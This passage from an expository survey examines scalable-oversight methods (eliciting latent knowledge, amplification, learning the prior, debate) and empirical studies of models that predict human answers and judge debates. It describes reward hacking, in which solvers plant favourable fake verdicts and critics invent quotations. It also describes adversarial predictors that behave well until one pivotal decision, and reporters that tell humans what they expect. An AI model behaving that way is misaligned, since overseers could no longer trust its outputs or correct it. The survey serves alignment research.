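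This is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome, and real training is more likely to produce some models than others. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. But Friedl and colleagues make the problem easier in one respect by assuming that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the 2021 work, describes the core difficulty as translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

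### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training methods that would reliably produce the direct translator. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes, and found a counterexample to each of the main strategies.

One idea was to reward reporters whose answers depend on more than the video. If two situations produce the same video but the diamond is missing in one, the human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the translator gives different answers. But a simulator could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any situation that fits the video, then describe that situation. Its answers would vary as much as the translator's but be no more honest than the original simulator's.

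Another idea was to penalise sudden changes in the answer. In a series of thefts, the screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the camera misses it. At that point the human simulator's answer flips from "no" to "yes", although hardly anything has changed in the room, while the translator's answer stays the same. But a model might store information as sentences, and the penalty would then fall on the translator, because inserting the word "not" is a tiny change inside the model that represents a large one in the world.

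A third group of proposals rewarded reporters for giving a second AI useful information. A reporter could pass on that information through its choice of wording or through arbitrary answers to questions people can't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

These counterexamples show that the methods can fail, but give little indication of how often they would. The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible failure was enough to reject a proposal. The center reports that its later approach centres on a different open problem, formalising the "presumption of independence", which is roughly the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. In 2026, Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

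### An overseer who knows what the model knows

The human simulator gives bad answers only because the person knows less than the model, and amplification could change that. Suppose a person with many helpers labels the third case in the table. One helper checks the timing of the frames, another asks what the motor near the camera is for, and together they discover the screen. The label becomes "no", and a model that predicts these answers gives the same answer as the direct translator.

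This works only if the tree knows everything relevant that the model knows. Christiano called the required property **ascription universality**, and thought that the safety of iterated amplification largely depended on whether HCH has it. Let A be a system that answers questions, and let C be any computation that isn't too complex relative to A. A's beliefs are its answers. C may not answer questions, so an observer has to ascribe beliefs to it, as one might infer what a chess program "believes" about the rules from its moves. A is ascription universal if it is better informed than every such C, under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C.

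"Better informed" also needs a definition, because even an excellent forecaster will sometimes be further from the truth than a poor one. Christiano's definition relies on the judgement of an observer with expectations E. For every bounded quantity X, and every suitable fact Φ about what A and C believe,

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]

where E_A[X] is A's own estimate of X. Suppose A expects a tunnel to cost €90 million and C expects €120 million. An observer who learns both figures should still expect €90 million, because A has already taken account of whatever C knows.

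The main difficulty is knowledge that nobody can put into words. C might try millions of programs and keep the one that predicts best. That program might have learned from a million photographs of tunnel walls which cracks lead to leaks, even though no one can say how it tells them apart. Its record gives the observer good reason to trust it, so A can't dismiss its predictions just because no one can explain them. The people in the tree would have to work out for themselves everything the program's success implies.

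Sometimes they could do this by studying the same data, but in other cases they would first have to translate. If C simulates every atom in a room with two people in it, the humans in the tree have to find out which arrangements of atoms correspond to the two people's thoughts. Christiano hoped that they could search for such translations and test them against other facts.

Protecting the tree from bad questions makes universality harder to achieve. Low-bandwidth oversight, for example, removes any skill that people can use only on longer inputs. The tree might still be universal from the viewpoint of someone who also lacks those skills, but it is unclear how much that should reassure people who have them. Christiano presented the definition of universality as preliminary. It doesn't specify precisely which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable, and he expected the practical versions of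 amplification and debate to need further ideas even if HCH were universal.

### Learning the prior

Another remedy, **learning the prior** (also called imitative generalization), lets people decide how to generalize from the data to new cases. Let D be a set of past questions with known answers, and D* a set of new questions. Researchers usually train a model on D and apply it to D*. The model's answers to D* then depend partly on quirks of its architecture and training, so this method can produce a human simulator.

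Christiano proposed to search instead for a text Z, containing the assumptions and rules of thumb that best explain the past data. People judge how plausible Z is in itself, and then take it as given when they answer questions. A model f learns to predict their answers. The search looks for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over all pairs (x, y) in D. The first term is the human judgement of Z's plausibility, and the second measures how well people who accept Z would have predicted the known answers.

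For example, let D contain 100 transit projects. Of the 50 with tunnels, 40 went over budget, as did 15 of the 50 without. The table compares three candidate texts, using natural logarithms and assuming that people apply each text exactly:

| Z | Log prior | Fit to the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any project has a 50% chance of going over budget" (prior 1 in 10) | −2.3 | −69.3 | −71.6 |
| "The chance is 80% with tunnels and 30% without" (prior 1 in 100) | −4.6 | −55.6 | −60.2 |
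| A list of all 100 outcomes (prior 1 in 2¹⁰⁰) | −69.3 | 0 | −69.3 |

The second text wins. The list fits the past perfectly, but people find it very implausible that those particular outcomes are the right assumptions, and it wouldn't help them forecast the next project. People then use the winning text to forecast a random sample of D*, and f learns to forecast the rest. f trains on questions from the same source as those it will answer, so it no longer has to generalize from easy questions to harder ones, which people have already done.

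One commenter pointed out that a predictor can perform well on average and still fail disastrously in rare cases. Christiano agreed, and said he aimed to reduce the problem to this familiar one. Without a method of this kind, developers would not even know which answers to train on.

The larger obstacle is that Z might have to be a library too big for any person to read if it is to match a neural network that has learned from billions of examples. Christiano suggested that amplification or debate could supply the judgements about Z, and that another model could produce each part of it on request. Finding a good Z may then be far harder than training an ordinary model. He thought the proposal might overcome one of the largest remaining conceptual obstacles to amplification and debate, but said that he had not come close to making a convincing argument that it was feasible.

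### Yudkowsky's objections to amplification

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote objections to Christiano's approach, and Christiano replied to many of them. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a person would have all of that person's good qualities, but he doubted that anyone could build one safely or that a large group of them would keep those qualities.

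Yudkowsky's argument about groups starts from people who operate a computer by hand. Each follows simple rules for changing symbols on paper, and together they might run a program that none of them understands. Their good intentions have no effect on what the program does, because nobody knows which symbol to change to make it behave better. Yudkowsky feared that whenever a consultation tree needed an idea beyond its members, it would either never find the idea or find it in the same way, by running something they didn't understand. His example was a tree of people who know arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, but who have to invent an advanced method for training neural networks.

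Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that a system made of good parts must be good. He argued that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever wins approval. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't optimise in this way, combine them in ways that add capability without adding such optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, in which case the plan would fail. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far people can split up intellectual work, and hoped to settle it by experiments on concrete tasks.

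Yudkowsky's second objection is that imitating something usually takes more ability than outperforming it. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. It is harder to build a program that plays Go exactly like a certain master than one that beats him. A system that can reproduce a day of human thought may therefore contain a great deal of computation that the human doesn't. If developers need to trust this system before they use it, they already need a way to make a powerful AI trustworthy.

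Jessica Taylor gave a related argument, based on a conversation with a colleague. Such a system might predict a person's plans by working out what the person wants and then using its own planning ability to find a way to achieve it. If it plans well but sometimes misjudges the goal, it could mistakenly predict a very effective plan for the wrong goal. Taylor was not fully convinced that prediction has to work this way.

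A weaker imitator avoids some of the danger, but it may also differ from the person in ways that people can't detect. Yudkowsky would have been fairly comfortable with an imitation known to be exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent, but he would not have trusted one that people merely couldn't tell apart from Christiano. Suppose somebody asks such an imitation for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. A test can confirm that the program solves them, but human inspectors might not notice if it also manipulated the computer's memory to send radio signals.

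Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He hoped instead that a more capable overseer, with access to the weaker model's internal workings, could spot hidden side effects, and that other techniques could find the situations in which a model would behave worst. If either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". His defence therefore depends on an overseer who knows what the model knows, as does the remedy for the human simulator.

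They also discussed training a million different predictors and discarding those whose predictions don't match real human answers. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one almost certainly would be too. By then he had become pessimistic about representing so many predictors implicitly in one model, and more hopeful about verifying models and making them transparent.

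### Hypotheses that wait for the right moment

A predictor might also give weight to the hypothesis that somebody is choosing its data. Christiano argued this about Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weights every computer program that could have produced its observations. A program n bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. Some short programs describe entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of them. Those beings could simulate worlds like ours, reproduce our observations exactly, and change them only when a prediction would influence an important decision.

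*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a post by a former sceptic, calls our world Predictoria and the other one Adversaria. A program that describes Predictoria has to specify its laws of physics, its starting conditions, and where the data come from. Nothing in Solomonoff induction makes a robot's camera a likelier source than the inside of a star. A program that describes Adversaria also needs laws and starting conditions, but Adversaria's inhabitants care only about worlds with decision-makers in them, so the program can specify the camera in fewer bits.

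If this makes the Adversaria program ten bits shorter overall, it starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the honest program. Both predict the same observations until Adversaria intervenes, so no earlier evidence can change that ratio. If everyone knew the moment of the intervention, the predictor would give the false data a probability of 99.9% at that moment.

The moment of intervention must also be specified. If Adversaria's weight is spread evenly over 1,000 possible moments, the predicted chance of an intervention at the first is only 0.1%. Each moment that passes without an intervention eliminates some of that weight. By the last moment, Adversaria's advantage has almost vanished, and the predicted chance is about 51%. The post quotes a reply in which Wei Dai suggested that Adversaria could keep its weight from falling by reusing its computers to simulate later moments.

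The post's author came to accept that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff induction doesn't treat itself as part of the world it predicts, so it assigns too low a probability to its data coming from a thinking being's surroundings. But the author still guesses that the problem doesn't arise in practice, because Adversaria would have to be a simple universe where intelligent life evolves quickly, has enormous computing power, and cares a great deal about influencing other universes.

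In the comments, one reader pointed out that a predictor limited to programs of a certain length and running time still has a firm bound on its total error. Another answered that a program with goals of its own could stay well within the bound by predicting correctly for years and saving its error for one decision. That reply seems right, since a bound on the total doesn't restrict when the errors occur. Another objection was that if every possible kind of simulator exists, the predictor can't infer what its own simulator wants. One commenter thought that real AI systems would reason with rough rules of thumb, as people do, and would be no more likely than people to be fooled.

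A predictor of human answers could have a similar problem even without other universes. Training would only have to produce a program that has its own goals and predicts people well in order to stay in use. Christiano and Cohen disagree about the relative weight of such programs, and therefore about how often a cautious imitator has to ask the person, and their disagreement applies here too.

Hubinger and several co-authors examined a more ordinary danger in their 2023 analysis of conditioning predictive models, which means steering a model by telling it what to assume. A model that predicts text has to estimate who wrote it, and the author may be another AI. Suppose AI systems write 1% of reports, and one in ten AI reports is brilliant, compared with one in 100,000 human reports. If the prompt calls for a brilliant report, the chance that an AI wrote it is 99%. The model then predicts what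 that AI would say, whatever that AI's aims are. This is a reason to ask for answers that a person could plausibly have written. A tree of small questions fits that advice better than a single request for the conclusions of a billion people.

### What experiments have found

Experiments with language models can test whether human labels bring out a model's knowledge or hide it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. People were right 60% of the time on the test pairs. Models given correct labels for other pairs reached 80%. Models given human labels did considerably worse, so those labels failed to bring out an ability the models had.

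This doesn't prove that the models had learned to imitate the people. Only 53.8% of the human labels on the training examples were correct, and labels so close to chance carry little information about the task. A better test would use systematic human mistakes, such as missing the bug that no engineer can find.

The researchers also had the models produce their own labels. Their method searches for a set of labels in which each one is easy to predict from the others, subject to simple rules, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. With these labels, the models again reached 80%. But labels based on what a typical person would believe could be just as coherent as true ones, so the method might find a human simulator. It also fails when the intended concept doesn't stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned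 the sun, the method did no better than chance.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when something else stands out more than the truth. The methods tested used either no labels or labels only for much easier questions. In one task, models had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, they had to judge whether political statements were accurate. Performance fell when the character expressed an opinion, and most methods sorted the political statements by party leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy.

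No method was reliable across these tests, and combining several helped only partly. The experiments on misleading features used a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the strongest current models might perform differently. Still, the experiments show that good results on standard tests can depend on truth being the most noticeable pattern in the data.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good the oversight of each example was, then asking it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will use what it knows to infer how ideal oversight would differ from the oversight it was trained on. But the model could also take an ideal evaluator to be a very careful person looking at the same camera.

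Other experiments give some reason for optimism. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 finding that a GPT-4-level model could do much better than the GPT-2-level model whose labels it was trained on. One explanation is that training stops before the stronger model learns the weaker one's mistakes, although the paper shows that improvement is possible even without stopping early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports earlier findings that the improvement is larger when the stronger model fits the weaker model's labels less closely. Training a predictor more thoroughly on human answers might therefore reduce the benefit.

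Models used to simulate people have the opposite problem. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), they have difficulty setting aside what they have learned. They reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them. That would be an advantage in X, but it is an error in Ĥ, because the predicted tree then consists of people who know things that H doesn't, and nobody has checked how else they differ from H.

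## How well models stand in for people: the measurements

The earlier calculations assumed an error rate for the predictor, often one wrong answer in a thousand. The 2018 amplification experiments don't show the real rate, because their "human predictor" imitated a short program. Other researchers have compared models' predictions with real people's answers, though seldom to study consultation trees.

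### What people conclude after thinking

Many questions in a consultation tree would take a person minutes or hours to answer, so training data for a predictor are expensive. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to predict such slow judgements. Participants used an app to answer estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and to judge whether politicians' statements were true. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that published the work, explains that people answer both kinds of question better when they have more time for thought and research. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects the project to iterated amplification, because distillation in the early rounds, when amplification is still weak, is much like predicting what a person concludes after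 some thought.

The researchers compared several algorithms, including collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's answer from the answers of people with similar records, as film recommendation systems do. In its ordinary form, this method can't predict answers to a question that nobody has answered yet. A consultation tree constantly produces such questions, and a language model can at least process their text.

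*Centaur* (2024) presents a language model trained to predict human behaviour in general. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models. Its predictions also generalised when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, or moved to an entirely new domain.

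Centaur's performance in new domains is encouraging, because nobody can list a tree's subquestions in advance. But beating other models doesn't show how close Centaur comes to a real person. Measuring that requires knowing how consistently people repeat their own choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions a separate inference, that Centaur works like the human mind because it predicts human choices. This matters here because two mechanisms that match on 160 experiments can still give different answers to a question that none of the experiments covered.

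### Predicting one person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, measured how consistent people's own responses were. They have since redone the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, and the figures here are the new ones. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, completed a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the same measures.

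The researchers gave a model some of this information about a person and asked it how that person had answered other questions. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, it matched the person's answer this often:

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic facts | 60.4% |
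| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model with the same information, trained on other participants' answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92% on that measure, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer's accuracy and the person's own consistency a model closes. Claude Opus 5.5 closed two thirds of that gap, and the smaller trained model closed almost four fifths.

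A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Someone who says "yes" with probability 0.9 on each occasion gives the same answer twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always predicts "yes" is right 90% of the time, even though it is a worse copy of the person than a model that says "yes" nine times in ten.

The figures also put rough limits on the total variation distance between model and person, although Park and colleagues don't calculate it. Suppose a person's two answers to a question are independent draws from the same distribution. If the model's answer replaces the second draw, the chance of a match with the first falls from 79.5% to 72.8%. This replacement can't change any probability by more than the distance between the two distributions, so the average distance is at least 0.067. It is at most 0.272, the share of the model's answers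 that didn't match the person's, because the distance between two distributions is never more than the probability that independent draws from them differ. For the smaller trained model, the limits are 0.043 and 0.248.

Even the low end of this range is a large error for a consultation tree. The verdict of a doubly-efficient debate carries over from predictor to person only if Kε is at most 1/3, where K is the computation's sensitivity and ε is the predictor's largest error. If ε were 0.067, K could be at most about 5. The largest error is at least as big as the average, so the true limit on K is probably lower. But the survey asks about politics, religion and family, and people may be much more predictable on a narrow factual question, such as whether a cost estimate includes maintenance.

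Much of the gain from the interviews came from ordinary inference. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, if a participant mentioned being enrolled in school, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

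Knowing more about a person did not improve predictions of how they would play the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Assuming everyone made the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players came closer than the real ones to the choice that would earn them the most money. A predictor built from what people say about themselves may therefore predict more calculated choices than those people make.

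### Questions of a new kind

A digital twin is a language model that receives detailed records about one person and answers in their place. Researchers had earlier created twins of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to over 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The twins were 72% accurate on answers that the researchers had held back, which was 88% of the people's own consistency.

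Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. The 1,784 people who took part and their digital twins answered the same questions, which gave 164 outcomes to compare.

Accuracy in this study means one minus the average error, with error taken as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also gave higher answers.

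| Basis of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The language model, with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The answers to more than 500 questions improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. They did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins predicted roughly how people in general would answer a new question, but they were poor at predicting who would answer differently.

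Park and colleagues found clearer signs of individuality. Their best simulations from the interview and survey answers matched the person on 73% of the questions and a generic simulation on only 64%. Simulations based on demographic facts alone matched the person on 61% and the generic simulation on 75%. Newer models may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The choice of questions probably also contributed, since the General Social Survey resembles the material that Park and colleagues gave their model, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar subjects. Because the studies differ in both respects, we can't tell from them which matters more. A consultation tree would often include unfamiliar questions, so the weaker result from Peng and colleagues is the more relevant warning.

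*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether models can predict a person's scores on personality questionnaires from text the person has written. Average errors were often low simply because the models' predictions stayed close to what is typical of people. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

### Predicting a population

A model can predict a population's answers perfectly and still predict each person's answer poorly. Suppose 60% of people would certainly answer "yes" to a question and the other 40% would certainly answer "no". A model that gives every person a 0.6 probability of "yes" is at distance 0 from the population, but at distance 0.4 from each person who says "yes" and 0.6 from each person who says "no". Its average distance from a person is 0.48.

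It is also fairly easy to predict populations' answers with low error. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts survey results without interviews or records of individuals. On held-out questions from familiar surveys, its predictions had a total variation distance of 0.045 from the real answers, compared with 0.056 when using the national figure. On new questions, the system's distance was 0.047, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.033 with a few examples in its prompt.

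Population figures are still useful when H stands for a group, such as the raters who settle a disputed step in doubly-efficient debate. Peng and colleagues' twins predicted groups moderately well. Their average answers were typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human averages, roughly the error expected from averaging the answers of eight to ten people. But even a distance of 0.033 is about twenty times the error that the debate protocol tolerates with K = 1.

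A model can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the group. Given the interview and survey answers, the simulations by Park and colleagues produced answers that varied only 87% as much as real people's. The average strength of the correlation between two survey questions was 0.21 for the simulations and 0.12 for the people. A group of predicted raters would therefore disagree less than the real group, and each rater's views on different subjects would be more predictable from one another than a real person's.

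### People and models as judges

Irving and colleagues expected a judge's verdict to be easier to learn than a full answer. Evidence is mixed on whether models judge debates as people do. Carro and colleagues compared people and language models on debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with ten specific questions about each. One was supersonic passenger aircraft. A person who believes that none ever existed is likely to think that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market.

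Each judge first chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the human judges started with the right general belief about the development and half with the wrong one. In consultancy, other judges questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which might be true or false.

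The study collected 507 human decisions across all conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy went from 51.3% before consultancy to 48.8% after it, a change that could be chance, but people became more confident.

After debate, the number of correct answers from 92 people rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). This improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 92 people who guessed would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Debate therefore corrected a group that had started out mostly wrong, but it did not make its members reliable judges. The final nine-point difference between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance with groups of this size. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

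After a debate, people's verdicts were more often right when they were highly confident. In a larger pool of judges, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of verdicts were that confident. Developers could keep these as training data and send the other questions to more people.

The model judges responded to the debates quite differently. Without any instructions about what to believe, their results were:

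| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the models, only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly missed significance. Most of the models could already recall the facts, so the debates could add little and might mislead them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it gives a judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief.

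They also instructed models to start from the true or the false general belief, as the human judges had, which makes each model a crude imitation of a person with that belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. In contrast, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some may have followed the first instruction at the expense of the second.

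These results matter for replacing human judges with models because debaters are trained on the judge's verdicts. If a debate makes people's verdicts more accurate but leaves a model judge's verdicts unchanged or makes them less accurate, a debater trained with the model judge receives different rewards from one trained with human judges. A developer therefore can't assume that a debate format that works for people will work equally well for a model judge, even if the model answers more questions correctly than people do.

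The study doesn't show how well a model trained to predict human answers would perform, because nobody had trained these models to predict the human judges. A good predictor should have started near 41% and risen to about 58% after the debates, as the judges did. GPT-5.2 scored 90.4%, so it imitated them poorly.

Matching people's overall accuracy wouldn't be enough either. If two judges each decide 60% of debates about yes-or-no questions correctly, they could agree on every debate or on as few as 20%. A test of Ĥ has to compare its verdicts with people's on the same debates, including those that people get wrong.

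### Judges who check and judges who take a critic's word

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest why some model judges benefit from debate and others don't. They measured how well a weaker model could label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. They did not train any debaters, but a training run would use these labels as its reward.

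In consultancy, the stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. In debate, it did the same, and a critic chose whether to argue for or against the answer, so neither had to argue for something it considered false. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic |
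|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair of Qwen models was 7.3 points. In the three successful cases, the critic helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Replies after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference.

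In all three successful cases, and in neither of the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful cases, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. With only five pairings, these two conditions are a plausible explanation rather than an established rule, and general ability could account for part of the pattern. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) later added mathematics problems and described the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

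If Ĥ has learned to repeat what a confident critic says, it may agree with people on most ordinary debates, because confident critics are usually right. It would disagree with careful people when the critic is confident but wrong. A developer could test for this by planting false criticisms and comparing how often people and Ĥ accept them.

### Training against a model judge

Debaters can adapt to the judge's weaknesses during training. In an early study, however, training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a lone consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024).

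*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* studied this process over a long training run. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts replace human ratings. A model based on Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

In the baseline, the solver wrote a solution and the judge assessed it eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In debate, the same model also played a critic, who wrote an objection before the judge decided and was rewarded with the remaining share. Neither method trained on the correct answers, but the researchers used them to measure accuracy. A third version trained directly on the correct answers to provide a rough upper limit.

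| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic made up about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the correct answers. It helped more after accuracy peaked: with the judge alone, the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas adding a critic kept accuracy near its highest level. This matters for questions without known answers, where nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

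In the baseline, the solver learned to add comments to its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's assessments also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. A person would probably have noticed a solution that contained its own favourable verdict. If so, replacing the human judge with a model introduces this weakness, and a test on ordinary solutions would miss it.

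Debate reduced this kind of exploitation but did not remove it. The word limits kept critics from winning by length. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, critics invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, although the replies consisted partly of accusations and text in capital letters.

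The reward had more influence on the debaters than their instructions did. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws, but late in training those critics rarely conceded and often raised trivial objections. They told some solvers to give wrong answers, but after training these solvers were about as accurate as the others. Good instructions to the debaters therefore can't make up for a judge who rewards the wrong things.

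The researchers also trained a critic with the correct answers, rewarding it for persuading the judge of the true verdict. It improved slowly, even though another version of the critic easily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge, whose verdicts were noisy and perhaps hard to change. Debate works only if true arguments are persuasive as well as available, and a model judge may accept different true arguments than people do.

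*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also discusses a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that had a less favourable outcome. Their solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and this exploitation got worse during training. The two experiments used different models and problems of different difficulty, so it is hard to say why their outcomes differed. Both compared the judge's verdicts with mathematical truth. If a judge is meant to predict human answers, developers would also need to know whether its agreement with people declines as the debaters improve.

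### The same tree with people and with predictors

All these studies compare single answers or verdicts. None of them runs the same consultation tree twice, once with people and once with a model trained to predict those people. We can't calculate from their results how much two such trees would differ, because that depends on whether the predictor's errors occur together and how often people higher in the tree correct them.

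A small experiment could measure the difference between using people and using a predictor. Ought's film-review study already split arguments into steps and collected several people's judgements of each step. Researchers could train a predictor on some of these judgements, then have people and the predictor work through new arguments separately. They could also combine the two, with people handling the top-level steps and the predictor handling those below, or the reverse. If people at the top corrected most of the predictor's mistakes, that combination would give nearly the same answers as people alone.

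Comparing the steps would be as important as comparing the final verdicts, because a person and a predictor might reject the same argument for different reasons and then disagree about the next one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that researchers studying oversight mostly check whether a judge reaches the right verdict, and much less often whether the judge has found the real flaw. *FindTheFlaws* provides long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with expert notes on where the errors are. On some of these tasks, experts did better than the best models tested.

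The experiment would be large but feasible. If trees of people accepted 40% of the claims and trees of predictors accepted 50%, researchers would need about 390 claims for each kind of tree to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ought collected about 56 judgements per argument, so the human trees would take about 22,000 judgements. At five minutes each, that is roughly one person's working year, plus the work of training the predictor. Using the same claims for both kinds of tree would probably reduce the number of claims needed.
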